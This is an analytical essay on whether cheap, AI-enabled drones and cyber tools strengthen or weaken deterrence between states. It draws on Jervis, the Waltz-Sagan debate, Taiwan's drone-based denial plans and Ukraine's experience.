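# Do easily acquired military AI capabilities stabilise or destabilise deterrence?

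## What deterrence, stability and easy acquisition mean

Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from attacking by convincing it that an attack would fail or bring it more harm than gain. The theory developed around nuclear weapons, which few states can build. Many more states can acquire drones and cyber tools that use commercial artificial intelligence (AI), and strategists disagree about whether the spread of these tools will make attacks between states rarer or more common.

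Morocco is one of the states now moving to acquire them. On 7 October 2026 its defence ministry signed a letter of intent with the French company Harmattan AI to buy, develop and produce the IRIFI, a one-way attack drone (an uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself on its target). According to the developer's specifications, reported in Militarnyi's *France Develops IRIFI Strike Drone With Range Of 2,000 km* (2026), the drone has a range of up to 2,000 kilometres, launches from mobile containers, navigates without satellite signals and uses an optical system to steer the last stretch of its flight. The letter is not yet a supply contract, and neither side has disclosed the price or the number of drones.

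A German order gives a better idea of cost. Berlin is paying about €300 million for more than 5,000 strike drones for Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026). That is no more than €60,000 each, averaged across two very different aircraft. The Seth X weighs 14 kilograms at take-off and flies up to 105 kilometres, according to OKDiario's *Alemania arranca la fabricación en serie de más de 5.000 drones*. The Anubis weighs up to 75 kilograms and carries up to 40 kilograms, and its data sheet gives a maximum flight range of 700 kilometres and a "tactical" range of 1,500. The Anubis presumably costs well above the average. The whole order still costs less than the €435 million that Croatia will spend on 18 rocket systems, which Militarnyi reported the same day.

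Lorenz Meier, who has a commercial interest in drone sales as the founder of Auterion, which supplies the drones' software, said in a statement carried by Resilience Media that this cost and pace make deterrence "something you can actually stockpile". But whether a stockpile deters a rival depends on what the rival concludes from it, and the rival may conclude that it should attack before the stockpile grows.

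### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening to inflict unacceptable harm in return. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. In the book review *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Swan compares denial to securing a parked car. A thief who sees a camera and an empty back seat moves on to an easier target.

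Taiwan is buying drones for denial. In August 2026 President Lai Ching-te's government was pressing parliament for T$210 billion over six years to buy some 210,000 military drones, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan president pushes $8b military drone bill ahead of crucial vote* (2026). That is about T$1 million (US$31,500) per drone. The opposition-controlled parliament rejected that plan and passed a larger one of its own, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan proposes extra $4.6 billion in defence spending for 2026*. In September the cabinet proposed a further budget, which includes more than 40,000 attack drones for use along the coast and more than 100 uncrewed attack boats, according to Infobae's *Taiwán destinará USD 4.590 millones adicionales para la compra de drones* (2026). Such weapons threaten a landing force rather than Chinese cities.

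Denial of this sort is demanding. According to The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), the defender needs enough lethal force at or near the likely point of attack to make victory impossible or very hard for the attacker, and the attacker has to know it. But the threat is hard to misread, because the invader triggers it by making contact. Small states have tended to favour this approach.

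Punishment depends more on persuasion. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that a defender must communicate a threat clearly, aim it at something the adversary values, make it believable, and leave the adversary confident that restraint will spare it. This reassurance is easy to forget when drones are cheap and plentiful. Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *What Deters and Why*, a study by the research organisation RAND, examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter attacks on other countries, and added four detailed case histories. They found that desperation drives aggression more often than opportunism does, and that threats can provoke a frightened state into attacking. All their cases involve a superpower protecting another country, so the findings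 apply imperfectly to a mid-sized state defending itself, although the warning about fear applies more readily than the rest.

### Stability in a crisis and in an arms race

Crisis stability means that no side would gain by striking first if it feared war was near. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) follows Schelling in defining this more precisely for nuclear powers, as a condition in which neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a surprise attack is called second-strike capability. When both sides have it and know that both do, they are in a state of mutually assured destruction. Counterforce, an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than on its cities or economy, threatens this arrangement.

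Crisis stability removes a motive for war but does not prevent mistakes. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a malfunction or human error produces an unintended hostile act, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but unknowingly crosses a rival's red line. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) uses the broader term "strategic stability" for a balance in which war happens only if someone deliberately chooses it.

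Arms-race stability concerns the years before a crisis. It holds when no side feels pressure to build more weapons because a rival has done so. Crisis stability can exist without arms-race stability, and vice versa. For example, two rivals may race to build submarines that neither could destroy in a first strike.

Two kinds of attack correspond roughly to these two time-scales. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 were an example. A pre-emptive attack aims to blunt a strike that the attacker believes is imminent. Fear of such a strike drove the mobilisations of 1914, when each side thought that moving first could disrupt the other's preparations. The gradual spread of a weapon mainly affects the incentive for preventive attack, since a state that expects its neighbour to own thousands of long-range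 drones in three years may prefer to fight now. The incentive for pre-emptive attack depends on how exposed each side's forces are at the time.

### Jervis's four worlds

In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis proposed a way to predict when a state's arms will frighten its neighbours. He started from the security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer often makes others less safe, even if nobody wants war. He argued that the strength of the dilemma depends on two variables.

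The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what the defender must spend to stop it. Jervis divided it into a question of money and a question of timing. The money question is whether a state needs more or less than a dollar of defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces, and the answer governs arms races. Jervis reasoned in words, but a simple series shows the mechanism. Suppose each side spends 50 cents on arms for every new dollar the other spends. If one side spends $100 million, the replies are $50 million, then $25 million, then $12.5 million, and the total never exceeds $200 million. More generally, if each side spends *r* dollars for every new dollar the other spends, total spending approaches 1/(1 − *r*) times the first outlay when *r* is below one, and grows without limit when *r* is one or more.

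The timing question is whether, with the forces that both sides already own, it pays to strike or to wait. That answer governs crises.

Jervis's other variable is whether anyone can tell offensive weapons and postures from defensive ones. If so, peaceful states can recognise each other, an aggressor's purchases give warning, and governments can negotiate limits on the weapons that attackers need. Combining the variables gives four worlds, which run from the most dangerous to the safest:

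- Offence has the advantage and the postures look alike. Peaceful states must buy what aggressors buy, and attack is the best protection. Jervis called this world doubly dangerous and thought Europe before 1914 came close to it.
- Defence has the advantage but the postures look alike. Arms still alarm neighbours, though each addition protects its owner more than it threatens anyone else. Most of history resembles this world.
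- Offence has the advantage but the postures differ. States can arm without alarming each other, and an aggressor's preparations show. Aggression may still pay.
- Defence has the advantage and the postures differ. Jervis called this world doubly stable.

Only the top and bottom of the ranking are firm. The middle worlds are dangerous in different ways, and the third could be worse than the second if the offence has a large enough advantage.

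Leaders' beliefs about whether technology favours attack or defence matter as much as the technology itself. According to Jervis, Europe in 1914 had the weapons for the safest world, since trenches and machine guns heavily favoured the defender, but its leaders believed the opposite and acted on it. No defence can stop a large nuclear attack, but nuclear weapons have much the same effect as a defensive advantage, because the attacker would be destroyed in return and a state can protect its retaliatory force for less than a rival must spend to threaten it. A weapon that nobody can stop may therefore make a rivalry more stable, provided that it can be used to retaliate but not to disarm the other side.

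Jervis also discussed an earlier version of the argument about cheap weapons. Early accounts of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that $20,000 missiles could destroy $500,000 tanks and far more expensive aircraft, which would have let peaceful states defend themselves at low cost. Later studies raised doubts, and Jervis declined to judge the matter. The war also showed how hard it is to classify weapons as offensive or defensive. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles were nominally defensive, but they gave cover to its attack.

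Drones are just as hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Range helps somewhat, because a weapon that cannot reach far into a neighbour's territory worries the neighbour less. By that test, Taiwan's coastal drones lean towards defence and the IRIFI does not. But one joint venture builds both the Seth X, which has a range of 105 kilometres, and the Anubis, which has a much longer range. A neighbour watching such a factory learns little about which model it will mostly produce next year.

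### Five properties of a weapon

The phrase "easy to build and hard to defeat" runs together several properties that bear on different parts of the theory.

The cost of acquiring a weapon largely determines how many states will own it. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and aims for 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). More owners mean multipolar competition, in which three or more rival states can each threaten the others. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, point out that the classic theory assumed only two rivals.

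The cost of stopping a weapon is a separate matter, usually measured by the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spends to send it. A delivery that the Pentagon announced in November 2026 shows the scale of the defender's problem. Yeni Şafak's *Pentagon delivers 'massive surge' of drones to US Middle East forces* reported that those forces received more than 24,000 counter-drone systems and some 1,300 one-way attack drones. The cost-exchange ratio can't be calculated from those counts, because it would require the price of each interception.

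Whether a weapon survives a first strike matters most in a crisis. Jervis observed that where a weapon is vulnerable matters more than whether it is vulnerable. A drone parked in the open at a known airfield gives its owner a reason to strike early, while one that is easy to shoot down in flight does not. Launchers in mobile containers reduce that pressure but also make preparations for an attack harder to spot.

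An aggressor's ability to take territory limits what it can gain. Holding territory requires troops, and drones, missiles and computer code can help or hinder troops but not replace them. A state with only drones can hurt or coerce a neighbour, but it cannot annex one of its provinces.

Finally, punishment depends on attribution, which means identifying an attacker confidently enough to respond. This is often hard with cyber operations. Trinkunas and Lin still write of "allegations" that the United States and Israel collaborated on Stuxnet, the virus that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010. But the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iran in 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026.

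| Property | Nuclear missiles | One-way attack drones | Cyber tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to acquire | Very high | Low | Low for common tools, high for tools against well-guarded systems |
| Cost to stop | Prohibitive against a large attack | Modest for one, high for hundreds at once | Varies; a software repair can disable a tool |
| Survives a first strike | Yes on submarines, less surely at fixed sites | Yes if mobile and dispersed | The code does; access to the target may not |
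| Can take territory | No | No, but can support or stop troops | No |
| User identifiable | Almost always | Usually, less so after a covert launch | Often slowly and with dispute |

The table leaves out how much harm each weapon can do, which matters for deterrence by punishment. A thousand Anubis drones would carry a payload of at most 40 tonnes, while the Hiroshima bomb had the force of roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Like submarine-launched missiles, drones may be able to survive a first strike, yet still do far less damage than the amount that made the threat of nuclear retaliation so persuasive. An argument that holds for one column of the table needs checking against each row before it is applied to another column.

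### Where AI comes in

AI has no column of its own because it is not a weapon. Lonergan, borrowing Michael Horowitz's comparison, likens it to electricity, a general-purpose technology that improves other things. Armed forces use it to sift intelligence, advise commanders, guide weapons, and attack or defend computer networks, and each use can affect deterrence differently. Private companies produce most of the innovation, and because AI is dual-use, civilian progress also spreads military ability.

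AI has a narrow role in the German-built drones. Auterion (2026) describes them as "AI-guided autonomous strike systems", but OKDiario reports that, by the company's account, a human operator designates every target and the software automates what follows, including the final approach. The software can do this without satellite navigation, which matters because jamming is one of the cheaper ways to defeat a drone, and a defender who can no longer rely on it has to shoot the drone down. AI therefore raises the cost of stopping the drone without changing its airframe or warhead. Russia already flies AI-equipped drones against Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia, but the analyst Rob Lee says in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) that automatic target recognition still makes many errors.

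Software also weakens Jervis's second variable. A neighbour can count aircraft and estimate their range, but it cannot see what the software lets them do, and an update can change that without physically altering the aircraft. Lonergan treats this opacity as a general obstacle to deterrence, which depends on how each side judges the other's capabilities and intentions.

A frontier system is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and few countries have the research staff, computing power and capital to build one. AI "cheaper than frontier" is AI that a state can get without those resources. It may come inside a finished product such as the IRIFI, or as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The line between the two moves because abilities that only frontier developers have at one date become cheap later, at rates that differ from task to task.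 A capability counts as easily acquired when a state of modest means can buy, copy or build it without frontier research, computing power or industry. Diffusion includes both owning a capability and being able to use it well. A government with 5,000 new drones still needs trained crews, current intelligence on targets and a supplier that keeps delivering.

### Three positions

One school holds that deterrence grows stronger when many states can each threaten an attacker with more damage than the attack is worth. This extends to cheap weapons the argument Kenneth Waltz made for nuclear ones. Its opponents expect the spread of cheap weapons to bring preventive attacks, more crises and more users whom threats do not deter. They share the concern about falling prices that Choussat (2025) calls "Proliferation by Default" in *AI and Cheap Weapons*. A third position, which Horowitz (2026) develops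 for nuclear-armed states, is that the effect depends on the setting, above all on how confident governments are that their forces would survive a first strike.

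## The case that widely held weapons stabilise deterrence

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, made the best-known argument that peace can survive the spread of a dangerous weapon and even benefit from it. No higher authority protects states, so each must provide for its own security. Waltz (1981) argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that the easier this is, the less often states will fight. By this reasoning, a weapon helps keep the peace if it makes conquest harder, discourages preventive and pre-emptive attacks, and makes blackmail less believable. Waltz thought nuclear weapons did all of this and concluded that their gradual spread was "more to be welcomed than feared".

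Waltz used "deterrence" only for threats of punishment and called denial "defence". Most of his argument concerns punishment, but the part about denial matters more for drones.

### Waltz's argument

The argument starts from the claim that a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, held that deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to destroy at least a fifth of its population and half of its industry. Waltz thought such figures absurdly high, because he believed governments rarely have a goal worth losing two or three cities for. He believed China could deter the Soviet Union in the late 1970s with some 200 unreliable missiles and obsolete bombers, because Soviet leaders could not be sure of destroying them all.

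Forsyth (2012) similarly points out in *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals* that a state with 100 warheads could lose half of them in a surprise attack and still strike back 50 times. Forsyth also cites Henry Kissinger's reflection on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union had 60 to 70 truly strategic warheads and the United States had about 2,000. Even the few Soviet warheads that survived an American attack could have done terrible damage.

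Waltz argued that small forces are also easy to protect, since warheads are light enough to hide and move. He suggested that a poor state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals infer that it had more. An attacker would have to know the number and position of all the real weapons, and that none would move or fire before the strike arrived. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest.

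Leaders become careful because war might bring such losses. Waltz contrasted the Cuban crisis with the Crimean War of the 1850s, which Britain and France entered with little information because they expected to win easily. Even uncertain retaliation can have this effect. Suppose a prize is worth 100 to an attacker and nuclear retaliation would mean a loss of 10,000. A 5 per cent chance of retaliation then carries an expected loss of 500, so the attack is not worthwhile even if conquest is certain. An attacker that wrongly puts the chance at 2 per cent still expects a loss of 200. Large errors of judgement therefore do not change the decision, which Waltz considered important because he thought miscalculation causes most wars.

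Nuclear weapons also remove one motive for conquest. States have often seized land to make themselves safer, and Germany planned its opening attack on France before 1914 partly for that reason. A state that relies on nuclear retaliation does not need the deep territory required for conventional defence, so it has less reason to fight for more land.

Waltz argued that a state that can already inflict unacceptable damage can stop buying weapons, whatever its rival buys. He took this point about arms races from the strategist Bernard Brodie, who observed that weapons that "do not have to fight their like" remain useful when superior types appear. Battleships had to fight other battleships, so the British *Dreadnought*, which had more powerful guns with a longer range, made older ones obsolete in 1906. Missiles aimed at cities do not fight other missiles, so an old missile that can reach Moscow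 threatens it just as much after Russia builds a better one. The old missile does have to survive an attack by the better one, but Waltz considered that a much simpler problem, and the only exception he allowed was a breakthrough in missile defence. He did not extend the argument to forces built for fighting wars, which have to match the enemy's, and he thought that arms races between such forces were hard to avoid.

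Waltz argued that a small state can deter an attacker even if carrying out its threat could bring about its own destruction. His reasons were that the attacker cannot count on its victim's restraint, and that people usually care more about keeping their own land than an invader does about taking it. He even thought that weak states would find it easier than superpowers to make their threats believable, because they protect only themselves and can lose everything quickly in a conventional war. But he expected nuclear weapons to protect only land that clearly belongs to the state holding them, which excluded the territories that Israel occupied.

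The long peace among nuclear powers supports Waltz, although it has been less automatic than he suggested. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* reviews a later book in which he debated Scott Sagan, a political scientist who doubts that military organisations can manage nuclear weapons as rationally as the theory requires. According to the review, Soviet foreign policy hardened after the country broke the American nuclear monopoly in 1949. The United States would probably have invaded Cuba in October 1962 without a settlement, even though it believed that some of the Soviet missiles there would be ready to fire. The reviewer also objects that many wars have no clear attacker. If each side expects the other to back down, the one more willing to risk disaster has the advantage. Waltz's best answer is that one side usually has more at stake and both sides know which. That is persuasive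 when an invader threatens a homeland, but less so when two states claim the same island.

### The parallel case for cheap weapons

Waltz described a "defensive ideal" in which every state had defences so strong that nobody would try to overcome them. He expected small nuclear weapons to bring the world closer to it. People who make the argument today expect the same of large numbers of cheap drones, boats and mines, many of them guided by AI. They claim that a weak state can use these weapons to make conquest fail without an ally or nuclear weapons.

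*Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, makes the most detailed case. The name comes from Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, who spoke in 2024 of filling the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed weapons to buy time for American forces. Pettyjohn and Campbell think Taiwan is better placed than American forces to carry out the idea, because drones launched from the island need less range and so cost less.

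The plan exploits the difficulty of landing an army by sea. The strait is 170 kilometres wide, and by one estimate the Chinese navy's amphibious ships can land about 19,000 troops in a single trip. The fleet would therefore have to cross many times, and a ship disabled on the first trip would miss all the later ones. Taiwan would not try to stop the opening bombardment, which would overwhelm its missile defences. It would hide its weapons, wait for the fleet to sail, and then attack in four zones:

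- From 80 to 40 kilometres offshore, long-range attack drones, explosive boats, underwater vehicles and cruise missiles would disable ships and use up the fleet's supply of interceptors.
- From 40 to 5 kilometres, mines would slow the landing craft while attack drones struck them in groups of 15 to 20.
- Over the last 5 kilometres, troops who could see the landing craft would attack them with small drones, missiles and rockets.
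- On the beaches, mines and small drones would pin down the soldiers who got ashore.

AI matters here because China would jam satellite navigation and radio links. In the outer zone, the drones would navigate alone and use their own sensors to attack any ship they met. Picking out the most valuable ships would require live tracking and long-range communications, which Taiwan could not count on having. Closer to shore, the drones would work much like the German-built ones, with an operator choosing each target and software steering the final approach. Ukrainian companies have developed cheap versions of this software. None of these tasks requires a frontier system, and the underwater vehicles could be little more sophisticated than a mine that counts passing ships before it explodes.

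*Hellscape for Taiwan* deals with invasion, but China could also try to blockade the island. *Towards a Layered Denial Strategy* (2026) proposes uncrewed boats for both problems and draws on Ukraine's use of them in the Black Sea.

The leading advocate of this case for Ukraine is Andriy Zagorodnyuk, its defence minister from 2019 to 2020. His Carnegie Endowment paper, *Ukraine's New Theory of Victory Should be Strategic Neutralization* (2025), argued that Ukraine does not have to destroy Russia's forces if it can stop them from doing their job. His model is the Black Sea, where boats, missiles and air strikes drove most of the Russian fleet away from Ukraine's ports. His *Foreign Affairs* article later that year, *The Only Security Guarantee Ukraine Can Trust* (2025), applied the idea to land. Drones, mines and constant surveillance have made parts of the front almost impassable, and he argued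 that widening those areas enough would make Russian offensives futile "and thus not worth attempting".

Zagorodnyuk shares Waltz's distrust of promises. Britain and France guaranteed Poland's security in 1939 but put no forces there, and the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, under which Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons in return for assurances, did not stop Russia from invading. Kuzan (2026) likewise asks in *Ukraine's best security guarantee* whether any Western government would risk war with Russia to enforce a new guarantee.

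The full argument is harder to find for the Baltic states. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have raised defence spending and built fortifications, but according to *How The Baltic Nations Are Preparing A Multilayered Defence To Russian Aggression* they have also tightened their ties with NATO. The Wilson Center's *The Drone Revolution* reports that in June 2026 Latvia signed an agreement with Ukraine to share drone technology that could lead to joint production. *Strengthening Ally and Partner Collaboration in the Unmanned Systems Realm* assumes that small countries cannot efficiently resist an attack alone, and argues that drones are valuable because they let these countries contribute more to an alliance. This is still an argument that cheap weapons stabilise deterrence, but it depends on allies.

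Even Ukraine had help from allies. Zagorodnyuk acknowledges that the United States supplied a substantial share of the weapons that broke the blockade, and he proposes continued American intelligence and a European force of roughly 120 combat aircraft to protect Ukrainian skies. Good evidence supports the claim that cheap weapons reduce a small state's dependence on allies, but the stronger claim that they can end it rests mainly on the plan for Taiwan, which has not been tested in war.

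That plan is also far from complete. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that Taiwan can make an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year and aims for 180,000 a year by 2028. In the Modern War Institute's *Hellscape Defense in Taiwan*, Wes Hutto of the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies doubts that Taiwan will adopt the strategy. He argues that armed forces buy fighter jets and large ships partly to display sovereignty, which matters especially to a government that few others recognise. He also expects voters who remember martial law to resist militarising the island, and he thinks the parties are too divided to agree on a new strategy. Parliament passed a larger drone plan than the government's, which suggests that the parties can at least agree on buying drones, but doesn't show that the armed forces will reorganise around them.

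### Can drones do what missiles do?

Waltz's premise about hiding and moving weapons carries over better than his others. A pickup truck carrying drones looks like any other pickup truck, and Pettyjohn and Campbell would add decoys, much as Waltz proposed dummy warheads. But many more drones than warheads have to survive, because one warhead can destroy a city, whereas denial requires enough drones to stop a fleet. Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that 100 long-range attack drones on their own would hit two or three ships. At that rate, 1,000 drones would hit 20 to 30 ships, or 10 to 15 if a bombardment destroyed half the drones first. The Chinese navy has more than 140 major warships. Forsyth's nuclear state, by contrast, could lose half its arsenal and still deter almost as well.

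Taiwan would do better by combining weapons. If it fired 50 Harpoon cruise missiles along with the 100 drones, the two salvos would damage about ten ships, because the drones would draw the defenders' fire. But the missiles would account for most of the hits, so cheap drones would add to Taiwan's expensive missiles more than they would replace them. Hutto notes that Taiwan's recent Harpoon purchase came to only 400.

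Brodie's point does not apply well to drones. An attack drone has to get past jammers, guns and interceptors, and some of the interceptors are themselves drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe one, the Surveyor, which costs about $15,000 and has shot down thousands of Gerans, the one-way attack drones that Russia sends against Ukraine. Drones therefore do have to fight weapons of their own kind, and a new interceptor or jammer can make last year's stockpile much less useful. Waltz made a single exception for nuclear missiles, a breakthrough in defence, but such breakthroughs are common in drone warfare.

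Advocates can reasonably reply that the drones' main targets are ships, vehicles and supply lines, which a state cannot redesign as quickly as its rival can update a drone. A warship also carries a limited number of interceptors, so even outdated drones can help to exhaust them, and drones are cheap to replace. This suggests that drones will remain useful, but it does not support the conclusion Waltz drew from Brodie, that a state could buy enough and then stop. Zagorodnyuk writes that success in the air will never be permanent, and that Ukraine must keep adapting and resupplying its forces to sustain it. If two neighbouring states both follow this advice, they will enter an arms race even if neither wants anything the other has.

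Rapid change also makes the outcome of a war harder to predict. If the attacker in the earlier example, for whom the prize is worth 100, would lose 30 from fighting whether it won or not, it gains from attacking only when its chance of success is above 30 per cent. Drones that cut that chance from 80 to 20 per cent turn an expected gain of 50 into an expected loss of 10. But an attacker that mistakenly puts its chance at 40 per cent expects a gain of 10 and goes ahead. The parallel with nuclear weapons seems weakest here, because a moderate error is enough to start a war, whereas with nuclear weapons even a large one made no difference to the decision.

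Pettyjohn and Campbell count unpredictability as an advantage, and they hope that the prospect of chaos and mass casualties will deter Beijing. Waltz, however, thought that uncertainty about survival restrains governments but uncertainty about victory does not. He cited Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 although it could win only if a series of unlikely events occurred. Making the defence visible is a better way to deter an attack. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend that Taiwan publish an unclassified review of its plans for drone warfare, partly so that China can see that it is ready to defend its beaches. But the more detail such a review gives, the more it helps China to prepare countermeasures.

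### Limited damage and weapons that states use

Waltz did not think conventional threats of punishment worked, because the threatened damage was "distant, limited, and problematic". The later *Nuclear myths and political realities* (Waltz, 1990) again contrasts the logic of conventional weapons with that of nuclear ones. He would probably have rejected any claim that drones deter the way nuclear warheads do.

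Waltz's theory still leaves advocates two answers. The first is that denial does not require great destruction. Waltz wrote that an unassailable defence would be fully dissuasive. The second is that, in his view, punishment need only be proportionate to what the attacker hopes to gain, after allowing for the chance of failure. Forsyth attributes a similar idea to John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, who said that the probable hurt only had to outweigh the probable gain. By this standard, a small country with long-range drones might deter a border raid or the seizure of an uninhabited island, because the attacker would gain little.

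The reply is much weaker when the attacker wants the whole country. Zagorodnyuk concedes that traditional deterrence no longer works on Vladimir Putin, who treats the war as existential and will absorb losses that would dissuade a leader with limited aims. The LessWrong essay *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* offers a more extreme reply, that massed drones could endanger far more people than the same weight of ordinary munitions, which would give states a deterrent they have never had. That would bring drones closer to Waltz's model, but it would also give a neighbour a strong reason to attack before such a force was ready.

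Governments can also use drones without ending a war. Waltz valued nuclear weapons for modest states because their "very existence works strongly against their use". He expected that if deterrence failed, a few warheads would sober everyone and stop the fighting. Armies in Ukraine use thousands of drones and keep fighting. Hutto points out that denying Russia a quick victory has meant more than four years of attrition, which is not an attractive model for Taiwan.

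Advocates can answer that a usable weapon makes a more believable threat. Few rivals would expect a nuclear response to a minor incursion, because it would be so disproportionate, but they would more readily expect a drone strike. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* that theorists overlooked several advantages that drones give to coercive threats, including the ability to sustain a long conflict. An invader who hopes to outlast its victim has less reason to attack a country that can keep fighting cheaply for years. This argument is strong when a state is deciding whether to start a war, but once the war has begun, the same endurance helps both sides continue it.

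Drones have a mixed effect on territorial ambition. They make land harder to seize, which discourages conquest for gain. But unlike nuclear retaliation, they do not free a state from needing territory for its defence. Taiwan's defence depends on a wide strait and few beaches suitable for landing, and Ukraine's on a deep zone where it can find and hit troops before they mass. A small country with an open land border has neither advantage, and might conclude that it would be safer with a buffer zone on the other side.

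### The limits Waltz set

Waltz preferred the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to either rapid spread or none. He considered it fortunate that they had spread slowly, to about seven states in 35 years, because this gave governments time to learn to live with them. Drones have already spread to far more countries than the ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states he imagined. According to the Hoover Institution, more than 90 countries operate drones, and over half of those are developing or buying armed versions.

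The slow pace also affected who obtained the weapons. A nuclear programme takes years of steady work by skilled teams, and Waltz argued that the least stable governments were the least likely to begin one because their leaders faced more immediate problems. But a government can buy drones under an ordinary contract, so his reason for expecting the least stable governments to go without nuclear weapons does not apply to cheap weapons.

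An advocate could reply that governments need not learn so slowly when their mistakes do less damage. A government that misuses a drone may lose aircraft or soldiers, or come off worse in a diplomatic dispute, but it is unlikely to lose a city. Many states also flew drones for surveillance or border patrol long before they armed them. This answers part of the worry about speed, but it would not help a government whose first serious mistake started a war with a nuclear-armed neighbour.

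Waltz also believed that a world with two great powers was more peaceful than one with several, because each knew where the danger came from and neither had to guess what a coalition would do. He did not think the spread of nuclear weapons would end this arrangement. He argued that becoming a great power took economic and political resources that a bomb could not supply, and that small nuclear forces did not "add up", because no government would let another decide whether to risk its own destruction on its behalf.

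Cheap drones will not turn Latvia or Taiwan into a great power, but allies can combine their strength by designing drones together, sharing stocks and sending them to one another in wartime, as Ukraine's partners do. This helps a small state with allies, but it brings back the problem that Waltz associated with the years before 1914, when governments had to estimate the strength and loyalty of whole alliances.

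He did argue that extra nuclear powers could make deterrence stronger. Soviet leaders considering an attack in Europe had to worry about British and French retaliation as well as American, and about China on their other border. Such worries, he wrote, "complicate calculations and strengthen deterrence". This makes sense when any one of the retaliating states could inflict a catastrophe, because each additional state gives the attacker another way to suffer one. With cheap weapons, each additional defender adds only limited harm to what the attacker would suffer, and the attacker may hope that some defenders will stay out.

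## The case that widely held weapons destabilise deterrence

Waltz expected governments to handle dangerous weapons carefully because carelessness could destroy them. Scott Sagan objected that armed forces, not governments, handle the weapons, and that they have their own habits and interests. In *More Will Be Worse*, a revised version of a 1994 article, Sagan listed three requirements for stable deterrence between two nuclear states: neither attacks while the other is still building its force, both have weapons that could survive a surprise attack, and nobody fires a weapon by accident or without authority. Waltz thought states would meet these requirements because they have every reason to, but Sagan thought many would fail.

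He drew his reasons from the study of large organisations, which follow routines instead of thinking each case through, settle for the first acceptable option, and contain units that protect their own budgets. He relied mostly on American evidence, because strong civilian control should make the United States the hardest case for his theory.

### Sagan's evidence and Waltz's answers

Sagan argued that officers find preventive war more attractive than civilians do because they tend to think war is inevitable in the long run, their doctrine favours seizing the initiative, and they see managing the world after victory as the politicians' job. In November 1954 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could "guarantee" success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons.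 The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb five years earlier, so its small arsenal had not ended talk of preventive war. President Eisenhower asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" He rejected the idea largely because of what would follow.

Sagan found the same split between military and civilian leaders elsewhere. The US Joint Chiefs favoured striking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, but civilians overruled them. The Soviet military prepared a similar strike in 1969, which the Politburo did not approve. Pakistan had a military government, with no civilians to overrule it, and in 1965 it attacked India to take Kashmir before India finished building up its forces.

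Waltz replied that a strike on a country without a bomb achieves little unless it also destroys the country's ability to try again. Otherwise the attacker must repeat the strike or occupy the country, both of which he called "forbiddingly difficult". Once the rival has even a few bombs, he argued, fear of retaliation should rule out an attack. He also denied that officers recommend force in crises more often than civilians do. Sagan accepted that Waltz may be right about military interventions in general, but not about preventive war. Sagan did not claim that the United States had come close to attacking. His evidence shows that a small arsenal does not deter all of a government's advisers, but the outcomes are consistent with Waltz's view that it deters the people who make the decision.

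Sagan showed that armed forces often resisted measures that would have helped their weapons survive an attack. In the 1950s the US Strategic Air Command planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases that a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed, and civilian analysts had to appeal to its superiors to change the plan. Navy leaders did not want missile submarines, which competed with ships for money. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages about its missile submarines through an undersea cable and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen where not to anchor. The Americans found and tapped the cable.

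Waltz answered that warheads are easy to hide and only a few have to survive. Nobody attacked these forces while they were vulnerable, which also supports his case. The only vulnerable force that an enemy destroyed in Sagan's account was Egypt's air force in 1967, which was a conventional force.

Most of Sagan's examples of accidents come from the Cuban missile crisis. The Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth on a scheduled test without considering how Soviet intelligence might interpret the launch. Officers in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without higher approval, and someone later altered the evidence. On 28 October the air defence command received a false report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, because a radar operator had inserted a training tape. Waltz answered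 that every nuclear state has had crude weapons at some stage and has kept control of them.

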